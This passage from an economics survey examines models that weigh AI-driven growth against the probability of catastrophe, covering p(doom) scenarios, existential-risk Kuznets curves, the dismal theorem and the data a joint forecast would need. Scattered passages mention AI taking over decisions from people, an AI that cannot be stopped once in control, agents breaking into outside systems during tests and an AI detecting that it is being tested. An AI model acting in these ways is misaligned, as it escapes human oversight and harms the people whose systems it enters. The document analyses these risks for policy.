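Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, divide the future into scenarios using four probabilities. The first, p₁, is the chance that transformative AI arrives, and p₂ is the chance that it then takes over the main decisions from people. Next comes p₃, the chance that its goals conflict with human well-being from the start. If they don't, p₄ is the chance that the AI fails to correct its goals when they later turn out to be harmful. The probability of extinction or permanent loss of human control is:

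p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If all four probabilities are 50 percent, p(doom) is 12.5 percent plus 6.25 percent, or about 19 percent. Growiec and Prettner know of no survey that asked experts for these four numbers, so they made up illustrative values to match well-known overall estimates.

Catastrophe could be immediate, for example if the AI diverted all energy and materials to its own purposes. It could also come decades later. An AI might maximise a measure of consumption that leaves out something essential, such as fresh water, and only later find a way to stop providing it. Side effects of rapid growth could build up unnoticed, or an AI that people depended on could stop working.

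In these scenarios, growth becomes explosive only if AI takes over, because slow human decisions would otherwise limit growth. Under this assumption, people cannot become very wealthy without great danger. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* has the same boom, but people stay in control. If such control is possible, people could have much of the growth without accepting this risk.

Growiec and Prettner compare growth of 30 percent a year with AI to 1.75 percent without it, using a discount rate of 3 percent. The table shows the highest chance of immediate extinction that their planner would accept, and how far off certain extinction would have to be for the planner to accept it. The last column, calculated from their results, shows the value of a year of life that their assumptions imply.

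| Risk aversion (γ) | Highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction | Shortest acceptable delay before certain extinction | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 42 years | 11 |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 196 years | 430 |
| 2 | 0.001% | 379 years | 47,000 |

They prefer γ = 1.5. The figure for that value is 0.28 percent, which one sentence in the paper misprints as 0.0028. If the danger instead rises steadily with the logarithm of consumption, their planner never accepts AI when γ = 1.5.

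The limit at γ = 2 is thousands of times lower than Jones's 4.9 percent mainly because it rests on a much higher value of life. Bounded utility also makes the planner cautious, but it does so in Jones's models too, so it can't explain the difference. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at the minimum consumption needed to survive, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. For an American who consumes $56,000 a year, the minimum would be little more than a dollar a year. At γ = 1.5, a whole life is then worth roughly $700 million, compared with the $10 million that US agencies use. Using Jones's value of 6 in the same comparison raises the acceptable risk from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent.

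Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much consumption people would give up to avoid the danger. With logarithmic utility, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. When consumption grows by 30 percent a year, a permanent cut of that size sets people back only about seven years. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety, and cite an estimate that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications are about safety. Their calculation gives the value of removing the risk, but it can't determine the right budget because it doesn't include what the spending would achieve.

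They add that the planner would pay at least 10 percent of consumption even at the risk estimated by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, which is below 0.01 percent. The calculation doesn't support that claim, because it assumes a 1 percent chance of each kind of failure after a takeover, for a total of about 2 percent.

### When faster growth makes survival more likely

Jones's planner can avoid all extinction risk by never using AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start from a world that is already dangerous because of existing technology. The hazard rate depends on the level of technology, and cumulative risk is the hazard rate added up over time:

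probability of long-run survival = e^(−cumulative risk)

Faster progress means less time at each level of technology. Suppose the world has to pass through a dangerous stage with a hazard rate of 0.5 percent a year, after which better technology makes it safe. If the stage lasts 100 years, the chance of survival is 61 percent. At twice the pace, it lasts 50 years and the chance of survival is 78 percent. If the world never becomes safe enough, catastrophe is certain at any speed. Stopping progress during the dangerous stage also makes it certain, because the hazard never ends. Going back to the technology of 1924 might lower the hazard rate for a while, but humanity would have to live through the invention of nuclear weapons again.

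Trammell and Aschenbrenner explain why danger might eventually fall with a model of safety policy. Technology A sets the most that people could consume, and they choose to consume a fraction x of it, giving up the rest for safety:

hazard rate ∝ A^α × x^β, with β greater than α

Since consumption C equals A × x, the hazard rate is proportional to C^β / A^(β−α). If consumption stays constant while technology improves, the hazard rate falls. Rich people have good reason to hold consumption constant, because extra consumption is worth little to them and their lives are worth a lot. Danger can therefore rise and then fall, which the paper calls an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern proposed for pollution. This requires the value of extra consumption to fall fast enough as people get richer. In an early draft, Aschenbrenner warned that catastrophe may be unavoidable if danger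 grows quickly with the size of the economy and the returns to research diminish rapidly.

The result applies to progress that speeds up everything relevant to safety equally. In a counterexample from the paper, safety measures improve independently of A, and the hazard rate is A/(1 + t)², where t is time. Cumulative risk is finite if A grows in proportion to (1 + t)^0.5, but infinite if A grows in proportion to (1 + t)^1.5, which makes catastrophe certain. AI could resemble this second case if its abilities improve faster than people can learn to control it. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that, if transformative AI is near, several years of developing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones could be very valuable.

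Developing new technology can also create risk. If each experiment carries its own fixed risk, doing the experiments sooner doesn't change the total, but faster growth adds risk if hurrying makes them more dangerous. In that case, the newer version of the paper, as quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), concludes that there may be a safest growth rate, which is above zero as long as existing technology carries any risk. The abstract of the December 2025 version adds that this rate "may easily be high".

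An invented example shows how high it might be. Suppose that the dangerous stage takes 100 years at today's pace and that existing technology has a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year. Suppose also that developing new technology adds 0.025 percentage points to that rate at today's pace, and that this addition quadruples whenever the pace doubles.

| Pace of progress | Length of dangerous stage | Risk from existing technology | Risk from new technology | Chance of catastrophe |
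|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of today's | 200 years | 0.200 | 0.0125 | 19% |
| Today's | 100 years | 0.100 | 0.025 | 12% |
| Twice today's | 50 years | 0.050 | 0.050 | 10% |
| Four times today's | 25 years | 0.025 | 0.100 | 12% |
| Ten times today's | 10 years | 0.010 | 0.250 | 23% |

In the model, doubling today's pace of growth slightly lowers the chance of catastrophe, while explosive growth, at ten times today's pace, nearly doubles it. The safest pace depends on the model's inputs, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner don't estimate from data. Their argument gives good reason to doubt that stagnation is safe, but it is only weak support for explosive growth.

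### The hazard rate, the planner and the off switch

None of these models uses a hazard rate estimated from observed catastrophes. Bond yields can't separate extinction risk from expected growth, and the extinction estimates from the 2022 tournament are judgments about the whole period to 2100. In Jones's model, the highest acceptable extinction risk in exchange for 10 percent growth without medical gains is 4.9 percent at γ = 2 and 1.9 percent at γ = 3, so the AI experts' median estimate of 3 percent is below the first limit but above the second.

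Jones also keeps the hazard rate constant, which ignores what the planner could learn from experience. A planner who thought that 0 and 2 percent a year were equally likely would start with an average estimate of 1 percent. After 40 years without a catastrophe, that estimate would fall to about 0.6 percent. In his models, a 10 percent chance of extinction is also no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Jones notes that many people would consider extinction worse, which would lower the acceptable risk.

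A model with a single planner leaves out disagreements between people that averaging cannot settle. At γ = 2, someone who consumes half the US average has a v of 2.5. In Jones's first model, that person would want to run the AI for 11 years and would accept an 11 percent chance of extinction, but someone who consumes twice the average has a v of 13 and would never switch it on. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders or company heads to make the actual decision, and suspect that these people are unusually willing to take risks.

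The planner matters even more to Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument, because in it the danger falls only if rich societies pay for safety. The researcher Carl Shulman, quoted in a comment on the forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, objects that Aschenbrenner's earlier draft treats safety policy as a single decision by the whole world. Each country has a reason to leave safety spending to others, because it bears the full cost of its own spending but shares the benefit with everyone else. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that faster growth can raise the risk if policy fails badly enough.

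The planner in Jones's first model can also switch the AI off at any time and keep everything gained so far, but Growiec and Prettner assume that nobody can stop an AI once it has taken over. Even before a takeover, stopping can be less useful if the developer has a close rival, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*.

Under Jones's formula, such a rival would lead the planner to run the AI for longer. Suppose the rival's AI accounts for half of the 1 percent annual hazard rate and will keep running whatever the planner does. Stopping then lowers the annual hazard rate by only 0.5 percentage points, so g/δ rises from 10 to 20, and at γ = 2 the planner runs the AI for 11 years instead of 4.5. Two countries that reason this way would each run their AI more than twice as long as they would if they could agree to stop together.

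## What a joint forecast of growth and catastrophe would need

Jones's dilemma model and the scenarios of Growiec and Prettner use invented probabilities of catastrophe, while GATE and the Anthropic Institute's scenarios leave catastrophe out. A joint forecast would derive both growth and the probability of catastrophe from the same account of AI progress. That requires a method for linking them and data that hardly anyone collects yet.

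### One path of AI progress for both outcomes

Suppose AI advances either fast or slowly over the next ten years, with these invented figures for each case.

| | Fast AI | Slow AI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 20% | 80% | |
| Growth per year | 10% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Risk of catastrophe over the decade | 10% | 0.5% | 2.4% |
| Output after ten years without catastrophe (today = 1) | 2.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

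An economist and a risk analyst working separately would publish the averages, 4 percent growth and a 2.4 percent risk of catastrophe. Both figures are correct, but together they describe a mildly risky boom, which occurs in neither case. The case with 10 percent growth has a 10 percent risk and accounts for 2.0 of the 2.4 percentage points of total risk.

Growth forecasts also tend to assume survival without mentioning it, since no statistical office would publish GDP after human extinction. If catastrophe here means extinction, the fast case makes up a smaller share of the futures in which anybody measures growth:

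(0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.995) = 0.18 / 0.976 = 18 percent

Average growth in the surviving futures is 3.9 percent instead of 4.0. If the fast case carried a 50 percent risk of catastrophe, it would make up only 11 percent of the surviving futures, and their average growth would drop to 3.3 percent. A more dangerous boom would therefore bring the growth forecast closer to ordinary rates.

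A joint forecast can also show where a policy would help. Halving the risk in the fast case lowers total risk from 2.4 to 1.4 percent, while halving it in the slow case lowers the total only to 2.2 percent. Cutting the chance of fast AI from 20 to 10 percent would lower total risk to about 1.5 percent and average growth to about 3.3 percent.

But that last calculation assumes that speed causes the danger. A race between the United States and China could cause both rapid progress and careless testing. A government that slowed its own companies without ending the race might then lose the growth and keep much of the risk. The ten-year horizon can also mislead, because if slower progress leads to the same dangerous systems in the following decade, most of the risk has only moved outside the forecast. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument about dangerous stages of technology is a reason to report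 the risk at each level of AI capability as well as for each year.

A forecast of the hazard also needs an account of how the harm would happen. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) points out that Jones's models and others like them assume that a misaligned superintelligence will harm people. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) instead maps the steps from an AI system to a particular harm and looks for safeguards along the way. A forecaster could then estimate how each step depends on AI's abilities and on who has access to them.

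### Weak links and the timing of harm

AI could cause harm years before it produces much growth. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks. Large economic gains come only after machines have taken over the vast majority of essential tasks, while an attacker has to damage only one. His example is an AI that is superhuman at software engineering, which somebody could use to hack the financial system or a virology lab.

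The CES production function used earlier to calculate the gains from automation also shows that losing an activity can lower GDP far more than expanding it can raise GDP. If an activity accounts for 2 percent of GDP, as software does, unlimited output of it raises GDP by only 2 percent at σ = 0.5. Losing 90 percent of it, with everything else fixed, cuts GDP by about 15 percent, to 1/(0.98 + 0.02 × 10), or 0.85, of its original level.

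| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | GDP if the activity becomes unlimited | GDP if 90 percent of it is lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +0.9% | −51% |
| 0.5 | +2.0% | −15% |
| 0.75 | +6% | −7% |

When σ is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, the possible loss is more than fifty times the possible gain. The calculation leaves out repairs and improvisation, which would limit the damage from a long outage. But economists estimate σ from changes that took years, and substitutes are harder to find in the first days of a crisis.

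Weak links could also delay explosive growth without delaying misuse, which requires AI that is very good at only a few tasks. Such AI could exist long before 2040, when output would be only 4 percent above its path without the acceleration, according to the Jones and Tonetti abstract that Marginal Revolution quoted in February 2026. The possibility of early misuse weakens the argument in Princeton (2026), which summarizes a discussion of Jones and Tonetti's work and concludes that explosive growth may take 75 years to arrive, so humanity may have time to deal with AI's existential risks.

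In slides for a talk on the same subject, Jones separates misuse by bad actors from the difficulty of controlling an AI more powerful than people. A joint model would therefore need at least two hazard rates. The rate for misuse would depend on how many people can use a dangerous ability. Jones notes, for example, that nuclear weapons are manageable because so few people have them. The rate for loss of control would depend on how much AI can do without human approval.

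### Climate models as a precedent

Climate economists already build forecasts in which growth and danger rest on the same assumptions. They start with the shared socioeconomic pathways, five stories about how the world could develop this century, each with matching figures for population and GDP. One describes rapid growth based on fossil fuels, and another rivalry between regions. Integrated assessment models then convert a pathway into energy use, emissions and warming. Some also include a damage function, which gives the share of output lost at each temperature, and subtract that loss from GDP.

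The Centre for Future Generations drew on these pathways for its AI scenarios. Its nine factors cover safety failures as well as abilities, including whether safeguards can prevent misuse on the scale of a million deaths and whether developers know how to make AI share their goals once people can no longer judge its work. The Centre also linked abilities to danger by setting aside futures in which developers don't know how to do this but AI cannot speed up AI research, because it considers misalignment less risky there. Turning the scenarios into joint forecasts would require giving each one a growth rate, a hazard rate and a probability.

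The damage function is the weakest part of the climate models. Robert Pindyck, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected in 2013 that modellers had made up their damage functions without theory or data to support them. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, add that studies using these models generally focus on the most likely outcomes rather than unlikely catastrophes. William Nordhaus, who built one of the best-known models, had already acknowledged part of the problem in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), where he calls studies of climate impacts "extremely crude" and says that few consider warming above 2.5 °C.

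Suppose, for illustration, that studies establish that 2.5 °C of warming reduces output by 2 percent. The loss at 6 °C would be 12 percent if damage rises with the square of temperature, but 66 percent if it rises with the fourth power. Both curves fit the evidence, so the forecast for a catastrophe depends on which one the modeller picked.

The problem is harder for AI. In climate change, physics connects emissions to temperature, which is measurable. There is no equivalent measure of how dangerous the world's AI systems are, so a modeller would have to invent one as well as the curve that depends on it.

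### Losses short of extinction

Most models of the tradeoff between growth and danger cover only extinction, or a loss of control treated as equally bad. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* uses a broader definition of catastrophe, which includes several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. Existential risks, which threaten humanity's long-term potential, are a subset of these catastrophic risks.

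Humanity could also lose its prospects without any single disaster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore adds two probabilities:

P(existential outcome) = P(existential outcome with a catastrophe) + P(existential outcome without one)

The second part includes a gradual and permanent loss of human power, during which GDP could keep rising. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, considers a future in which AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions, which a forecast of total output would not reveal. Harm can even raise GDP. According to *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026), deepfakes and manipulative advertising may do so. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) proposes tracking health, security, human agency and the strength of institutions separately,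 though someone would still have to decide how to weigh them against each other.

The best evidence on losses of income comes from research on rare disasters, much of it by the economist Robert Barro, which measures how often consumption has collapsed. Nordhaus summarises a study by Nakamura, Steinsson, Barro and Ursúa of 24 relatively developed countries over the last century. A country's chance of entering a disaster was 1.7 percent a year, which implies about a 16 percent chance over a decade. On average, disasters lasted 6.5 years and consumption fell by 30 percent.

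Poorer countries have fared worse. Nordhaus examined 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 and found that output per person fell by at least 15 percent in 11 percent of ten-year periods, and by more than half in 1.1 percent. A joint forecast could start from these rates and estimate whether AI makes such collapses more or less common. The rates are a poor guide to a worldwide catastrophe, because countries in the sample could usually trade with unharmed countries.

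A joint forecast would need to treat deaths separately from lost consumption. *Averting Catastrophes that Kill* explains that a fall in consumption slightly reduces everyone's well-being, while people who die lose all of theirs. In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2019) convert mass death into an equivalent fall in consumption and estimate that avoiding major pandemics is worth at least 10 percent of annual consumption.

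Jones's utility function for γ = 2, which is 7 − 1/c, can similarly be used to convert deaths into equivalent losses of consumption. Killing 3 percent of the population lowers total utility from 6 to 5.82, as much as a permanent 15 percent fall in everyone's consumption. Extinction is equivalent to an 86 percent fall, which would leave Jones's average person with about $5,700 a year. Billions of people live on less than that and value their lives, so the function is unreliable for the losses that matter most in a forecast of catastrophe.

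The same accounting should include the lives AI saves. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* suggests that AI's medical advances could matter more for well-being than its effect on growth, as they do in Jones's dilemma model.

### Several catastrophes at once

Preventing one disaster changes the value of preventing another. Martin and Pindyck illustrate this with two disasters that will each halve consumption at a future date unless society prevents them. With γ = 2, people facing only one disaster would give up 33 percent of their present and future consumption to prevent it. If both are coming, preventing one is worth 40 percent, because the other will leave people poorer and make each remaining dollar more valuable. Preventing both is worth 60 percent, which is less than twice the value of preventing one.

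If each prevention programme costs 35 percent of consumption, each passes a cost-benefit test on its own, but society should run only one. This is because, after society pays for the first programme, preventing the second catastrophe is worth 33 percent of remaining consumption, which is less than the cost. An agency that studied AI, pandemics and climate change separately could therefore recommend more spending than makes sense overall.

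Martin and Pindyck's method can also include "bonanzas", events that raise consumption. Suppose an AI boom will double consumption by the date of a single disaster. Preventing that disaster is then worth 25 percent of consumption instead of 33 percent, since people will be richer and miss the lost income less. Preventing extinction becomes worth more, because richer people place a higher value on their lives. A joint forecast that includes the boom could therefore justify less protection against recessions and more against extinction.

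*Death and Destruction in the Economics of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2017) assumes that catastrophes are independent. AI could break that assumption by making engineered pandemics, cyberattacks and war more likely at the same time. One safeguard might then reduce several risks at once, which would make it worth more than a study of any single risk suggests.

### The dismal theorem

All these calculations need a probability for each size of disaster. Weitzman (2008) argues in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that we cannot learn this probability from experience for the most extreme disasters, and that expected-utility calculations can break down as a result. He calls this result the dismal theorem.

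The value of an extra unit of consumption is proportional to c^(−γ), where c is a person's current consumption, so it rises as people become poorer. At γ = 2, a 90 percent fall in consumption makes an extra unit worth 100 times as much. To decide how much to sacrifice today to protect the future, economists need the average of this value over all possible futures.

The average is finite if the logarithm of consumption follows a normal distribution with a known spread, because the probability of larger disasters then falls faster than their harm rises. But economists have to estimate the spread from limited data, and allowing for error in that estimate turns the normal distribution into Student's t, which has fatter tails. With ten degrees of freedom, a fall of more than five standard deviations has a probability of about 1 in 3,700, compared with 1 in 3.5 million for the normal distribution.

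As disasters get larger, their probability falls as a power of their size, while the value of an extra unit of consumption rises exponentially, so the average of that value is infinite. More data make the tail thinner, but the average stays infinite for any finite number of observations.

Weitzman doesn't recommend infinite sacrifice. He assumes that consumption cannot fall below a minimum D, and derives that minimum from λ, the value of avoiding society's destruction in multiples of annual consumption per person:

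D = (1 + (γ − 1)λ)^(−1/(γ−1))

At γ = 2, the minimum is about 1 percent of today's consumption if λ is 100 and about 0.1 percent if λ is 1,000. The value of protection is now finite, but it grows without limit as λ rises, and nobody knows λ. Models of AI risk have a similar problem, because their results depend heavily on the assumed value of life.

Nordhaus replies that the theorem requires both fat tails and the assumption that zero consumption is infinitely bad. He argues that this assumption leads to absurd choices, such as society spending $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of impact were 1 in 10²⁰.

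He also argues that real economic disasters don't have fat enough tails to make the average infinite. He measures the tail with an exponent k, where the chance of consumption falling to a fraction x of its former level is proportional to x^k. A smaller k means a fatter tail. For declines in output per person since 1950, he estimates k at 4.2 for all disasters and 2.4 for those that destroyed more than 70 percent of output. Taking k as 3, he concludes that the average becomes infinite only if γ is at least 4, which he considers higher than economists normally observe.

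Nordhaus's draft seems to contain an error that makes this conclusion too reassuring. If the chance of a fall to x is proportional to x^k, the average of c^(−γ) is infinite once γ reaches k, not k + 1 as the draft has it. That threshold is 3 for his chosen k, and only 2.4 for the worst disasters. Jones's tables include γ = 3, so Nordhaus's data don't clearly rule out the theorem. The data don't establish it either, because the estimate for the worst disasters is imprecise and the most extreme observations come from Liberia.

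Nordhaus's stronger argument is that the theorem concerns the expected loss from a danger but includes no policy for reducing that loss. If nothing could stop the largest asteroids, they should not affect spending, however much damage they would do. For AI, a forecaster therefore has to estimate both how likely the worst outcomes are and how much a particular safeguard would change them.

Weitzman answered an earlier version of the critique in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to his particular formal version of them. Nordhaus agrees that extreme events deserve careful attention, and his 2010 list of candidates includes "robotic enslavement".

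### Choosing without reliable probabilities

Robust decision-making means looking for a policy that does tolerably well across many plausible probabilities. Suppose a government can choose fast, guarded or slow AI development, with growth of 10, 5 or 2.5 percent a year for a decade, but doesn't know whether AI is fairly safe or very dangerous. In the next table, the value of each outcome is the chance of survival multiplied by Jones's utility at γ = 2. Regret is the difference between that value and the value of the best choice the government could have made if it had known how dangerous AI was.

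| Policy | Extinction risk if AI is safe / dangerous | Value if safe | Value if dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1% / 20% | 6.55 | 5.29 | 0.90 |
| Guarded | 0.5% / 5% | 6.35 | 6.07 | 0.19 |
| Slow | 0.5% / 0.5% | 6.19 | 6.19 | 0.36 |

A government that follows the maximin rule, which picks the option with the best worst case, chooses slow development. One that minimizes its largest possible regret chooses guarded development. A government can apply either rule without knowing the probability that AI is dangerous.

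Another method is to calculate the probabilities at which the best choice changes. In this example, fast development has the highest expected value if the chance that AI is dangerous is below 20 percent, guarded development if it is between 20 and 58 percent, and slow development above that. People who can't agree on an exact probability may still agree on the range.

The results of these methods still depend on which possibilities the analyst includes. If guarded development carried a 10 percent risk in the dangerous case instead of 5 percent, its largest regret would rise to 0.44, and the regret rule would favour slow development. Weitzman's problem therefore still applies when the analyst chooses the worst case.

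The decision in the table is also final, while a real government could start slowly and learn. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* cites a result by Acemoglu and Lensman that gradual adoption of a transformative technology can be best when its harms are uncertain and companies don't bear all of them. Such caution is useful only if the government collects evidence while it waits.

### The data such a forecast would use

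*The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* lists probabilistic risk estimates and early-warning indicators among the gaps in research on existential risk. Some of the data needed for these exists, but researchers collected most of it for other purposes.

| Subject | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI's abilities | Test scores, time horizons | Links from scores to work automated and to harm |
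| Incidents | Reports by companies and outside investigators | Near misses, and the amount of use behind them |
| Use of AI | Business surveys, usage records, counts of chips | How much authority AI systems have |
| σ | Past prices, wages and spending | Values for AI and for sudden disruptions |
| Safety work | Rough estimates of effort | How much risk each measure removes |
| Expert judgment | Separate forecasts of growth and extinction | Risk at each level of AI progress |

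The same test score can mean different things for growth and for danger. An AI system that completes a task half the time is of little use to a hospital that needs it to work every time. But an attacker who can use the same system ten times, with independent results, has a 99.9 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A joint forecast therefore needs two measures from each evaluation: reliability in ordinary use and the chance of at least one success in many attempts.

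AI companies disclosed in 2026 that their own agents had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests. Such reports show that a kind of failure is possible, but an annual count of them is a poor measure of how common it is. The count rises if AI becomes more dangerous, if people use it more, or if companies disclose more incidents. Telling these causes apart would require companies to report how many comparable runs ended without incident.

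Near misses can help estimate how often a disaster that has never happened will occur, but the estimate depends on whether safeguards fail independently. Suppose 20 serious incidents occur each year, and one becomes a catastrophe only if three more safeguards fail. If each fails 10 percent of the time independently, a catastrophe should occur about once in 50 years. If the first safeguard's failure raises the chance of each later failure to 50 percent, the expected interval is two years. A forecast based on near misses would therefore need incident reports that record which safeguards failed together.

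A business survey of AI adoption counts a firm that uses AI to draft emails the same way as one that lets it move money or control machinery. The first use may raise productivity with little danger, while the second could add to both growth and risk. Data on computing power also leave out this difference, because they show how many AI systems could run but not what people allow them to do.

The evidence on σ comes from past automation, and small changes in method can move the results. Jones and Tonetti's estimate of the gain in 2060 fell from 19 percent in February 2026 to 13 percent in the March version. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, mainly because the author expects AI to be more general than past machines and so less limited by weak links. Researchers could test this directly by observing how firms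 respond when AI makes one part of a job much cheaper. For damage, they could study outages of payment systems or cloud services, in which an essential service disappears for a few hours.

Information about safety work may be the most valuable item for policy. Jones considers it easy to justify spending $100 billion a year on safety, which is a third of 1 percent of US GDP, or about $300 per American. If a life is valued at $10 million, the spending pays for itself if it lowers each person's risk of death by 0.003 percentage points a year. If AI carries a 1 percent risk over twenty years, safety work would have to remove about 6 percent of that risk to break even. Experiments could measure how often a safeguard stops a simulated attack, but that would not show how well it works against an AI that detects it is being tested.

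Surveys could fill part of the gap with the least effort. The 2022 tournament asked about growth and extinction separately, so someone who held both of the AI experts' median forecasts could consistently put the risk of extinction in a world with growth above 15 percent anywhere from 0 to 12 percent. Karger and colleagues have already asked for growth forecasts under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. Adding a question about the risk of catastrophe in each scenario would produce a joint forecast, and researchers could check whether the answers average to each person's overall estimate. They would also need to ask how government intervention would change the risk, because a correlation between speed and danger doesn't show how a slowdown would affect the danger.

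### Why past survival tells us little

A record without catastrophes sets an upper limit on the hazard rate, but the limit is useful only if the record is long. If n years pass without a catastrophe, the highest constant yearly risk that would give at least a 5 percent chance of that record is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Period without extinction | Length | Highest yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens* | About 200,000 years | 0.0015% |
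| Since the first nuclear weapons | 81 years | 3.6% |
| Since ChatGPT's release | About 4 years | 53% |

The first row bounds the risk from natural dangers such as asteroids, which have been present throughout human history, but not the risk from AI. Four years without a catastrophe since ChatGPT's release rule out almost no plausible hazard rate, and the systems in use then were less capable than the ones forecasters worry about.

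Even the limits in the table may be too low because of a selection effect. Anyone who looks back at human history will find that humanity has survived, whatever the true risk was. Philosophers disagree about how far this weakens the evidence, since a low risk also makes it more likely that anyone is there to look. The selection effect is much weaker for disasters that leave most people alive, so forecasters can learn more about how large disasters begin and spread from records of pandemics, wars and industrial accidents than from the absence of extinctions.
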